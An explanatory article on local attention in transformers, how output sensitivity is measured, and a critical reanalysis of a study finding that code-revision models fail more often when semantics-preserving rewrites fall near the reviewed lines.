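# Local attention in transformers and the sensitivity of their outputs to changes near the text a task refers to

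## What do "local attention" and "sensitive output" mean?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text. A transformer's central operation is attention, in which the network processes a token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) by taking in information from other tokens and giving each of them a weight. Attention is local when most of that weight falls on nearby tokens.

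People ask language models to work on one part of a longer text, for instance to fix a line of code that a reviewer has criticised. The part that the task points at is the referenced region. In code revision, rewriting lines close to that region can disturb the model's output more than the same rewriting further away, even if the program still behaves exactly as before. This pattern is the proximity effect, and a rewrite that preserves behaviour or meaning is a semantics-preserving change. The common explanation for the effect is local attention, which means that attention concentrates on local context. However, "local" can mean near to two quite different places, and "disturb" can refer to at least two different measurements.

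### From tokens to a prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A separate program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the paper's English–German system. Each entry has an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that the network learns in training. In the original model, each vector had 512 numbers. The network then processes only these vectors, one for each position in the text.

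The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) writes this sum as $X_j = \sum_k c_{kj}$, where $c_{kj}$ is the output of component $k$ at position $j$.

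After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. To generate text, the model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation.

Only attention mixes information across positions, as Chowdhury (2026) spells out term by term for a standard layer in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. So if a change on line 2 of a file alters text that the model writes after line 10, the effect must have passed through attention somewhere. But the same is true of every influence that an earlier token has on a later position, so naming attention as the cause of the proximity effect explains almost nothing. An explanation has to connect the effect to how the attention weights are distributed.

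### Inside an attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, and so gets a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ for each position. To update position $i$, the head compares the query from $i$ with the keys from the positions available to it, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

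$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A final matrix transforms $z_i$, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

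If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A token that scores one point higher than another therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight, and even the lowest-scoring token here gets 9% of the total. Raising one token's score also lowers the weights of the others. If the third score rises from 0 to 1, the weights become 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212.

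Whether these weights are local depends on how far the tokens are from the attending position. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measure this as the average distance to the attended tokens, weighted by attention. If the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 fall on tokens at distances 0, 1 and 2, the average distance is 0.425 tokens. If the weights are reversed, it is 1.575 tokens. Locality in this sense is a matter of degree, and it describes one head at one position on one input.

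The original transformer had eight attention heads in each layer. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 12 in each of its 12 layers, so every position has 144 separate sets of attention weights. Any statement about where "the model" attends therefore describes either an average over heads or a selection of them.

Two further facts limit what we can learn from an attention weight. First, Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads there. The query and key matrices determine the weights, while the value and output matrices determine the content that moves. Second, after the first layer, the vector at position $j$ no longer describes token $j$ alone, because earlier heads have added information from other positions to it. A head deep in the network that puts a heavy weight on a closing bracket may therefore be reading information about the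 function that the bracket closes.

### Masks and positions

The sums above run only over positions up to $i$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. This keeps the model from using the tokens it has to predict. If the mask hides the third token in the worked example, the weights of the other two become 0.731 and 0.269.

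An encoder does not apply the mask, so each position can attend in both directions. A decoder applies the mask and writes text one token at a time. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues joined the two. Its encoder processed the source sentence, and its decoder had extra attention layers whose queries came from the translation so far and whose keys and values came from the encoder. Models of the GPT type keep only the decoder and put the prompt and the answer into one sequence. In these models, "close to the token being produced" means close to the end of the context, and a greater influence of tokens there is called recency bias. In an encoder–decoder model, the input and the output are separate sequences, so the distance between a token in one and a token in the other has no obvious definition.

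By itself, unmasked attention ignores token order, so shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. To account for order, the original transformer adds a positional encoding to each embedding, which is a vector of sines and cosines of the token's position.

Two later methods act inside attention, and they differ in how much locality they build in. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key, two entries at a time, through angles proportional to the token's position. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, position then affects the score only through how far apart the two tokens are. RoPE lets a head use distance but does not make it favor nearby tokens. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) points out that the distance enters through sines and cosines, which rise and fall, so nothing guarantees a lower score for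 a token further away. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) proposed attention with linear biases (ALiBi) in *Train Short, Test Long*. ALiBi does favor nearby tokens, because it subtracts $m\,|i-j|$ from each score, with a slope $m$ that the designers fix for each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. For three tokens with otherwise equal scores at distances 0, 1 and 2, the steepest slope gives weights of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, while the gentlest leaves all three within 0.002 of one third. The open model BLOOM uses ALiBi, but Li finds that most openly documented decoder models since 2022, including the Llama and Gemma families, use RoPE. Where their heads are local, the locality must come from training or some other part of the design.

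### Two ways to measure sensitivity

Output sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when a given part of the input changes. Researchers usually compute one number for each input token, in one of two ways.

The direct way is blank-out: remove or replace a token, run the model again and compare. If $f_w(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability (or the logit) that the model gives to output token $w$ on input $\mathbf{x}$, then the score of input token $i$ is

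$$f_w(\mathbf{x}) - f_w(\mathbf{x}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ is the input without that token. This is the form in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If the probability of the word `if` falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the score is 0.30. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, use a relative version, the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer as a proportion of its original value. A score can also be negative, in which case the model does better without the token.

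How a token is blanked matters more than the formula suggests. Deleting a token moves everything after it one place closer to everything before it, so the positions change along with the content. A placeholder keeps the positions but puts something odd into the text. Replacing the token with a plausible alternative avoids most of the oddity. A semantics-preserving change is a replacement of this kind, and it is convenient because for most tasks we know in advance that the substance of the output should not change.

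The other way uses calculus. Gradient influence is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ of one input token:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f_w(\mathbf{x}) \right\rVert$$

It measures how fast the output would change if the numbers in that embedding changed very slightly. The double bars reduce a vector of several hundred derivatives to a single length, which discards the sign. The gradient takes less computation than blank-out because one backward pass through the network gives it for every token, whereas blank-out needs a separate run for each.

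The two measures can flatly contradict each other. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network that shows how:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At $x = 0$ the output is 0. It climbs to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. For an input of $x = 2$, blanking the input to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, the largest change possible, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, because the function is flat there. This flattening around the input is known as saturation. Something similar can happen when a language model is already almost certain of its next token: a nudge to the decisive input token moves the probability very little, and deleting that token may overturn the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues' own remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along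 a straight path from a blank baseline to the real input and multiplies by the length of the path. Here the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2, the length is 2, and the product recovers the full change of 1.

The slope can also be nonzero when a replacement changes nothing. The function $x(1-x)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0$, but its value is the same at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so jumping from one point to the other leaves the output unchanged. Replacing a token is always a jump rather than an infinitesimal step, because token embeddings are separate points.

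Blank-out can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The output may then shift because the text is strange, regardless of what the missing token contributed. Ferrando and colleagues list this among the limits of the whole family of methods. The proximity effect is a claim about rewrites, so replacement with realistic code is the measure that fits it. Gradient influence takes less compute, but may or may not agree with that measure.

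### Three claims about nearness

Suppose a decoder model receives the following prompt, and its task is to write the corrected line directly after line 10.

```
 1  def mean(xs):
 2      total = sum(xs)
 3      return total / len(xs)
 4
 5  def report(ys):
 6      grand = sum(ys)
 7      print(grand, mean(ys))
 8
 9  # Review comment on line 3: fails if xs is empty.
10  # Corrected line 3:
```

The referenced region is line 3. Lines 2 and 6 contain the same kind of statement, and the same harmless rewrite works in both, because `sum(xs, 0)` gives the same result as `sum(xs)` in Python. Line 2 is next to the referenced region but far from where the output begins, while line 6 is further from the region and closer to the output.

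Someone who calls the model's attention "local" could have any of these claims in mind:

- Attention favours tokens near the position being produced. At the end of line 10, the heads give most of their weight to lines 9 and 10.
- Attention favours the referenced region. The heads give a large share of their weight to line 3 and the lines around it, wherever those lines stand in the prompt.
- The output is most sensitive near the referenced region. Rewriting line 2 changes the corrected line more than rewriting line 6 does. This is the proximity effect.

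Attention that favours the end of the prompt may not favour the referenced region. For example, a head might give 0.90 of its weight to lines 9 and 10 and spread the remaining 0.10 over the rest of the prompt. That head is clearly local, but line 3 receives almost none of its weight. If anything, a preference for recent tokens would make line 6 matter more than line 2, which is the opposite of the proximity effect. The favoured tokens also change as the model writes, and once it has written `return total`, the nearest tokens are ones it generated.

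Heavy attention to the referenced region does not make the output sensitive to changes there, either. Suppose that, as in the worked example, a head puts a weight of 0.665 on one token and 0.090 on another, with the first in line 2 and the second in line 6. For simplicity, suppose also that each value is a single number and the weights stay fixed. If the rewrite of line 2 shifts its token's value by 0.1, the head's output moves by about 0.07. If the rewrite of line 6 shifts its token's value by 2, the output moves by 0.18, which is more than twice as much even though that token has less than a seventh of the weight. In the extreme case, a network that had learned to represent `sum(xs)` and `sum(xs, 0)` identically could put all its attention on line 2 and still write the same correction for both.

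Greater sensitivity to nearby changes does not show that attention is local either. Line 2 is close to line 3, but it also defines `total`, which line 3 uses. Even if rewriting line 2 does disturb the output more, the cause could be a head that looks up the definition of `total` at any distance. Such a head would produce the same result if the definition were forty lines higher. Related code tends to sit together, so when we compare near and far rewrites, we can easily mistake an effect of relevance for an effect of distance.

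Attention in this example could still be local around the referenced line. In earlier layers, heads at line 3 might gather information mostly from the lines next to it, and heads at the end of the prompt might then read the result from line 3. The attention weights at the position being produced would not show this locality.

In many tasks, such as completing code at the cursor, the text the task refers to is right next to the position where the model is generating output. A rewrite close to one is also close to the other, so an experiment on such a task alone cannot separate the effects of the two distances.

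## What happens to code revisions when code near the reviewed lines is rewritten?

In code revision, a tool receives a whole function with the reviewed code marked, and writes the function out again with the requested fix. The marked code can be anywhere in the function, so a rewrite can be close to it without being close to the end of the prompt. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) used this task to test five tools on code that had been rewritten without changing what it does. The tools failed more often when the rewrite was closer to the reviewed code, which the researchers took as further evidence that "model attention is heavily localized and surface-dependent". The effect in their data is small, though, and their scoring method may have produced some of it.

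### The review cases and the tools

The cases come from a set of 167,799 that Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022) collected from open-source projects for *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*. Each case consists of a Java method (a function that belongs to a class), one reviewer's comment on it, and the version the developer wrote in response. The referenced region is the code that the comment refers to, which is enclosed by a start tag and an end tag.

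The code that needs changing may lie partly outside the span. In one of Tufano and colleagues' examples, the comment is "else is redundant" and the tags enclose only `return null`, but the right revision removes the `else` around it.

Pirouzkhah and colleagues tested five tools:

- T5-small, an encoder–decoder model with about 60 million parameters (learned numbers), which Tufano's group had trained on this dataset
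- LLaMA-7B, trained on the same data with LoRA, a method that adjusts a model through a small set of added weights
- LLaMA 3.3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V3, three general models without special training for the task

All five tools date from 2024 or earlier. Each had ten attempts at a case and succeeded if one of them matched the developer's version exactly. The researchers kept 2,032 of the 16,780 test cases from Tufano's group, all of which at least one tool could solve. T5-small solved 96% of these, and the other four tools each solved between 51% and 59%. All five solved the same 464 cases.

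The median method has only 46 tokens after the rewrite, and the median revision changes three of them. The median distance between a rewrite and the tagged span is 8.5 tokens, or roughly one line of code, so even a "distant" rewrite in this study is usually only a few lines away.

### Nine rewrites

The researchers wrote a program that applies nine kinds of rewrite, one at a time. This gave them over 10,000 variants of the 2,032 methods. (The conference abstract of *Consistent or Sensitive* (2026) mentions ten kinds and over 18,000 variants, with the same largest drop.)

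The researchers changed the reference answer in the same way as the input. Suppose a reviewer asks for a null check before a call to `save()`, and the rewrite wraps the method in a try-catch block. The reference answer then contains both the null check and the try-catch block, and the model's output has to reproduce all of it to count as an exact match. The researchers also used a looser measure, edit match, which requires every edit in the reference but allows additional ones.

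The table shows the drop in each measure for the 464 shared cases. Every tool solved all 464 in their original form, so a drop of 20% means the tool failed on a fifth of the rewritten versions. Each range runs from the least affected tool to the most affected.

| Rewrite | What it does | Exact-match drop | Edit-match drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| If–else swap | Negates each condition and swaps the two branches | 20.4–45.2% | 14.0–25.8% |
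| Dead exception | Adds an exception that can never occur | 7.5–22.7% | 4.5–15.5% |
| Dead assignment | Adds an assignment that never runs | 6.5–23.7% | 3.7–16.0% |
| Try–catch wrapper | Wraps the method body and rethrows any exception | 6.0–22.7% | 3.3–14.2% |
| Line swap | Swaps two neighbouring, independent statements | 11.1–33.3% | 11.1% |
| Return via variable | Stores the result in a new variable before returning it | 11.1–33.3% | 2.0–16.2% |
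| Definition–use break | Defines a second copy of each variable and uses the copy from then on | 24.5–38.0% | 4.3–23.9% |
| Random names | Renames variables to five random letters | 8.1–16.8% | 3.5–11.0% |
| Shuffled names | Reassigns the method's variable names among its variables | 13.4–19.9% | 4.6–16.2% |

For the two renaming rewrites, the program also updated any names in the review comment.

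Some of these rewrites may change what the code does. The definition–use break copies the expression that gives a variable its first value. If the original line is `Item a = queue.poll();`, the rewrite adds a line like `Item qwert = queue.poll();`, and the program takes two items from the queue instead of one. Pirouzkhah and colleagues inspected over 100 methods and their variants by hand, but acknowledge that edge cases remain. Such mistakes are common in this line of research. In *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, Hort et al. (2025) checked 39 published transformations and found that 23 changed what the code does.

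### How large are the drops?

Exact match fell by an average of 12% (LLaMA 3.3-70B) to 24% (LoRA-tuned LLaMA) across the nine rewrites. *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) also found losses in program repair, of over 50% under several rewrites.

The headline figure of 45.3% is for the LoRA-tuned LLaMA, but it is unclear which cases it covers. In the summary table in Pirouzkhah and colleagues, it applies to the 1,048 cases that this tool could solve, and the tool's largest drop on the 464 shared cases is 24.5%. But their detailed table for the shared cases lists a drop of 45.2% for the same tool. DeepSeek V3's largest drop also differs between the tables, at 33.3% in one and 38.0% in the other.

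I would trust the detailed table here. Its five results for the if–else swap correspond to 31, 42, 19, 38 and 28 failures out of 93, as I would expect if all the tools were tested on the same cases. If so, the drop of about 45% is 42 failures out of 93, with a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way.

The line-swap results come from far fewer cases. They are all multiples of 11.1%, or one ninth, which suggests that only nine of the shared cases allowed this rewrite and that a drop of 11.1% is a single failure.

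Some of the failures may be due to chance rather than the rewrites. The tools' output is partly random, and the researchers chose cases that a tool had solved at least once in ten attempts. A tool that solves a case in one attempt out of ten on average has a 65% chance of meeting that standard, and then a 35% chance of failing all of the next ten attempts even if nobody changes the code. Running the tools again on the original methods would show how often this happens, but the study reports no such test. This problem inflates the drops, but it wouldn't explain a larger drop for nearby rewrites than for distant ones.

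### Failing the fix or tidying the code

The gap between exact match and edit match matters more. On the return-via-variable rewrite, T5-small lost 33.3% on exact match but only 4.0% on edit match. So it made the requested change in nearly all cases, but in about 29% of them it also changed something else, perhaps by turning `String result = name; return result;` back into `return name;`.

The choice of measure can change the ranking of the tools. The LoRA-tuned LLaMA and DeepSeek V3 look about equally fragile on exact match, with average drops of 24% and 23%. On edit match, the LoRA-tuned LLaMA is the most stable of the five tools, with an average drop of 6%, and DeepSeek V3 is the least stable, at 16%.

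Pirouzkhah and colleagues deliberately count it as a failure when a model tidies the code by undoing the rewrite. They argue that the model is pulling the code back towards forms from its training data, when it should be applying the fix to the code it was given. This is a fair test of consistency, but a developer might be glad to have an `if` statement that never runs removed, and exact match cannot distinguish that from a botched fix.

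Exact match can reject valid revisions even when nearby code hasn't been rewritten. Tufano and colleagues inspected 100 revisions that failed exact match despite their model's high confidence, and judged 62 to be valid answers to the reviewer's comment. In most of those, the developer had also made a change that the reviewer hadn't asked for. The later study reduces this problem by using only cases where the tools had already matched the developer's revision of the original method.

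### The regression

To find out which features of a rewrite go along with failure, Pirouzkhah and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to about 33,000 results, each of them one tool's success or failure on one variant. If $p$ is the probability of an exact match, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 E + \beta_3 R + \beta_4 L + u_{\text{rewrite}} + u_{\text{tool}}$$

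The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. The terms on the right are:

- $\beta_{\text{position}}$, which depends on where the rewritten code lies relative to the tagged span, with "entirely before it" as the baseline
- $D$, the distance in tokens from the rewritten code to the span, which is zero where they overlap and is an average if the rewrite touches several places
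- $E$, the number of token edits that the rewrite made
- $R$, the number of token edits that the correct revision requires
- $L$, the length of the rewritten method
- $u_{\text{rewrite}}$ and $u_{\text{tool}}$, the random intercepts, which give each kind of rewrite and each tool its own starting level

Raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$, the odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means success becomes more likely. The odds ratio for distance is 1.125, so tools did better when the rewrite was further away. For rewrites entirely inside the tagged span it is 0.502, so the odds of success are about half those for rewrites before the span.

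### One token or one standard deviation?

The paper never states the unit of distance, so the odds ratio of 1.125 could mean a large effect or a small one. If the unit is one token, moving a rewrite 20 tokens further away multiplies the odds of success by $1.125^{20}$, or about 10.5, which would raise a success rate of 80% to 98%. But researchers often standardise their predictors before fitting such a model, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018) explain in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* that each coefficient then describes a change of one standard deviation, and the intercept describes a case with average values. The standard deviation of the distance is 20.4 tokens, so if distance was standardised, the same move would raise success from 80% to only 82%.

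Two of the study's own results show that the unit must be the standard deviation. The average variant has a distance of 15.42 tokens, 9.82 edits from the rewrite, 5.86 edits in the correct revision, and a length of 58.95 tokens. If the coefficients were per token, the log odds for such a variant, with the rewrite before the span, would be

$$1.359 + 0.118(15.42) - 0.181(9.82) - 0.335(5.86) - 0.019(58.95) \approx -1.68$$

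This corresponds to a success rate of 16%. The tools actually averaged between 75% and 88% on the rewritten methods. With standardised predictors, the predicted success rate for the same variant is $e^{1.359}/(1+e^{1.359})$, or about 80%.

The marginal $R^2$ also suggests that the predictors were standardised. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* describes it as the share of the total variance that comes from the fixed effects (everything in the formula except the random intercepts). Pirouzkhah and colleagues report 5.9%. With a per-token coefficient, distance alone would contribute a variance of $(0.118 \times 20.42)^2 \approx 5.8$, compared with about 4.0 for the random intercepts and chance together. The marginal $R^2$ would then be more than half, unless the other predictors cancelled most of the variance from distance. With standardised predictors, all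 the fixed effects together contribute about 5% of the total variance if we ignore correlations between them, which is close to the reported figure.

### How much does nearness matter?

The table shows the results on this reading. Each success rate changes one feature and leaves the others at the baseline or the average.

| Feature | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Success rate | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
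| Before the span (baseline) | 1 | 80% | 3,418 |
| After the span | 0.821 (0.747–0.902) | 76% | 1,389 |
| Overlapping it, the rest after | 0.795 (0.674–0.939) | 76% | 394 |
| On both sides, no overlap | 0.710 (0.644–0.784) | 73% | 2,710 |
| Overlapping it, the rest before | 0.568 (0.493–0.656) | 69% | 453 |
| Overlapping it and on both sides | 0.566 (0.506–0.634) | 69% | 1,864 |
| Entirely inside the span | 0.502 (0.399–0.632) | 66% | 137 |
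| Distance, 20.4 tokens more | 1.125 (1.076–1.176) | 81% | |
| Size of the rewrite, 8.3 edits more | 0.835 (0.809–0.862) | 76% | |
| Size of the revision, 9.4 edits more | 0.715 (0.694–0.736) | 74% | |
| Length, 42 tokens more | 0.981 (0.937–1.027) | 79% | |

Distance makes little difference for rewrites outside the span. The predicted success rate for a rewrite before the span rises from 78% at a distance of zero to 80% at the average distance, and reaches 93% only at 217 tokens, the longest distance in the data.

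The size of the required revision and the size of the rewrite both have much stronger effects than distance. Pirouzkhah and colleagues describe distance as having the strongest effect of all the predictors, and it does have the highest odds ratio, but the strength of an effect depends on how far its odds ratio is from 1 in either direction. The odds ratio of 0.715 for the size of the required revision is as strong as one of 1.40 in the other direction. The length of the method has no clear effect.

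Changing the tagged code itself matters more than distance. A rewrite inside the span lowers success from 80% to 66%, or to 64% once we also account for its distance, which is always zero. Only 137 variants, about 1.3% of the total, are like this, so the estimate is rough. But another 2,711 variants partly overlap the span, and most of these also have clearly lower success rates.

The exception is rewrites that overlap the span and otherwise come after it, which do no worse than rewrites entirely after it and slightly better than rewrites on both sides that never touch it. If only nearness mattered, we would expect every kind of overlap to do worse than every kind of non-overlap.

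A rewrite at the span may also do harm simply because it changes the code that the tool has to edit, so that the tool needs to make a different edit from the one it got right before. This can also happen just outside the span, as in the "else is redundant" example. The regression accounts for the size of the revision, but not for whether the rewrite touched the lines that the revision changes or code that those lines depend on.

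Tidying could also produce a proximity effect. A model that is already changing one line may be more likely to clean up odd code on the next line than ten lines away. Exact match would then fail more often for nearby rewrites even if the requested fix were always correct. The researchers ran the regression only on exact match because they saw similar trends in their other measures. Running it on edit match would show how much of the effect remains when tidying no longer counts as failure.

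Averaging the distances also obscures where the changes are. A rewrite that changes one place 1 token from the span and another 59 tokens away gets a distance of 30, the same as a rewrite with a single change 30 tokens away.

The regression also treats its results as more independent than they are. Each review case appears about 16 times on average, in different variants and with different tools, and some cases are harder than others. Harrison and colleagues warn that treating grouped measurements, such as those of chicks from the same clutch, as independent makes false positives more likely. The model has no random intercept for each review case, which would account for much of this dependence. It also assumes that distance has the same effect on all five tools. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow, though the p-value for distance is so small (about 0.0000002) that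 the effect may well remain significant in a better model.

Even taken at face value, the fixed effects explain only 5.9% of the variance. Adding differences between tools and between kinds of rewrite raises this to 22%. Nearness has a detectable average effect, but it helps little in predicting whether a tool will fail on a particular method.

### Pointing the model at the tagged code

If the tools fail because rewrites draw them away from the reviewed code, then emphasising that code might help. Pirouzkhah and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

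- repeating the tagged code inside the review comment
- inserting the review comment into the method, directly after the tagged span
- asking the model to reason step by step about how the comment relates to the code

The table gives the average change in exact match over the nine rewrites, in percentage points.

| Tool | Repeated code | Inline comment | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
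| T5-small | −16.3 | −41.3 | not tried |
| LoRA-tuned LLaMA | −5.4 | −3.5 | +0.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | −1.8 | −15.1 | +3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.8 | −28.8 | −11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +3.3 | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Ten of the 14 averages are negative, and none of the gains is large. The two smallest gains would become slight losses without one kind of rewrite, return via variable. It is also unclear which cases the averages cover. The researchers say they used each tool's own set of solved cases, but 43 of the 45 starting values exactly match those implied by their results for the shared cases.

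Inline comments did the most harm, and they lowered the average for every tool. An inline comment sits right next to the tagged span and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the proximity effect would predict this drop. But the researchers did not test the same comment elsewhere in the method, so we cannot tell whether its position caused the drop.

The inserted comment may have hurt T5-small regardless of its position, because Tufano and colleagues had removed all inline comments from the methods in its training data. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the drop, since the LoRA-tuned LLaMA learned the task from the same data and lost only 3.5 points. Scoring could also contribute, because a model that copies the inserted comment into its answer fails exact match unless the scorer removes the comment first.

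The results cover only rewritten methods, so they don't show whether an inline comment hurts the tools just as much on the original methods. If it does, the comment makes the tools worse at code revision in general, whether or not the code has been rewritten.

### What about attention?

Pirouzkhah and colleagues changed inputs and compared outputs. Their results are good evidence that the output varies with the form of the code even when its meaning stays the same. They attribute this to local attention, but they did not measure attention weights or otherwise test that explanation.

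The regression fits poorly with a simple version of that explanation, in which the tokens of the tagged span take in the change from their neighbours. Rewrites after the span do slightly more harm than rewrites before it. Four of the five tools are decoder models, whose causal mask prevents the span from attending to later code, so rewriting that code cannot alter the model's internal vectors at the span. If the damage came mainly through those vectors, later rewrites should do less harm than earlier ones. The comparison is complicated by T5-small, because its encoder attends in both directions and the regression pools all five tools.

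The failed attempts to emphasise the tagged code also leave open whether more attention to that code would help. Repeating a line in the prompt may not lead a model to give it more attention, and nobody checked whether it did. Researchers would have to change the attention weights directly to find out.

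## How much of a trained model's attention goes to nearby tokens?

Local attention can explain the proximity effect only if attention is local on a scale similar to the few tokens or lines over which the effect appears. On average, trained transformers give much more weight to a nearby token than to a distant one. But this average combines heads that behave very differently, and much of the total weight often goes to the first token of the text, however far away it is.

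### Measuring locality

Researchers mostly use three measures. For one head at position $i$, the mean attention distance is

$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(i-j),$$

which Vig and Belinkov average over every position in a collection of texts. Attention entropy measures how widely the weight is spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln i$ if all $i$ tokens get equal weight. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to an even spread over $e^{H}$ tokens. Entropy does not depend on distance, so a head that always attends only to the previous token and one that always attends only to a token 400 positions back both have an entropy of 0.

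The window share is the part of the weight that falls on the last $W$ tokens, including the attending token itself:

$$S_i(W) = \sum_{j=\max(1,\,i-W+1)}^{i} a_{ij}$$

Suppose a head at the 101st token of a text has these weights:

| Token it attends to | Distance | Weight | Rescaled without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| The previous token | 1 | 0.17 | 0.425 |
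| An earlier word | 40 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| The first token | 100 | 0.60 | |

The head's mean attention distance is 61.4 tokens, and only 37% of its weight falls on the last ten tokens. If we leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the mean distance drops to 3.4 tokens and the share on the last ten tokens rises to 92.5%. The entropy falls only from 1.03 to 0.90. So whether a head looks long-range or local can depend on whether we count the first token.

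### The first token as a sink

Attention heads often give much of their weight to the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that in GPT-2 small, an average of 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and some heads gave it more than 97%. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that gets a very large weight but carries very little information. It cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

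The weights of a head have to sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. Vig and Belinkov suggest that the first token serves as this default. It does little harm there, because the value vector of the sink token is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains. The head's output is then approximately

$$z_i \approx (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}\, v_j$$

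The fractions inside the sum are the rescaled weights in the table, and they show where the head gets its information. The factor in front, 0.40 in the example, measures how strongly the head writes that information to the residual stream.

Leaving out the sink therefore shows more clearly which other tokens a head attends to, but it hides how little some heads contribute. If a head puts 97% of its weight on the first token, rescaling the remaining 3% to 100% before averaging over heads makes this nearly inactive head count as much as any other.

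Including the attention sink causes the opposite problem. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) points out that a sink head resembles a head that reads distant content, because its mean attention distance is large and it gives little weight to the more recent half of the text.

### Early measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Much of the early work was on BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues examined its attention heads in *What Does BERT Look At?*, one of several studies that found heads specialising in position, grammar or meaning.

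Vig and Belinkov measured the mean attention distance of GPT-2's heads the same year and found that it varied widely, even within a layer. They used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences averaging 27.7 tokens and left out the first token. The heads' mean distances had a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. For comparison, a head that attended evenly to everything available in a 28-token sentence would have a mean distance of about 7 tokens.

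One head attended mainly to the previous token, almost regardless of the text. Another had a mean attention distance of 14.2 tokens, the longest of any head, but an entropy of only 0.41, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about one and a half tokens. This head attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which were often far apart. On average, attention distance was longest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero).

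Averaging over texts can also make attention look more local than it is on any one of them. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, summed BERT's attention weights over many 128-token inputs. In the sum, each head's weight centred on the attending token or one of its immediate neighbours. On a single text, attention was more scattered in the early layers and concentrated on full stops and commas in the last layers. Summing spreads out the weight on punctuation because its position varies between texts, while even a weak preference for neighbouring tokens adds up because they are always at the same distance.

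### Can a model manage with local attention alone?

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, first measured locality in trained models, and then trained new ones that had only local heads in their encoders. Their first measure was a gradient influence within a single layer,

$$\beta_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathbf{Y}_i}{\partial \mathbf{X}_j} \right\rVert,$$

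where $\mathbf{X}_j$ is the vector that enters the attention part at position $j$, and $\mathbf{Y}_i$ is the result at position $i$. They computed it for BERT on 100 sentences from each of four language tasks. The influence was highest on average for tokens within two positions of $i$, lower for more distant tokens with a grammatical link to $i$, and negligible for the rest.

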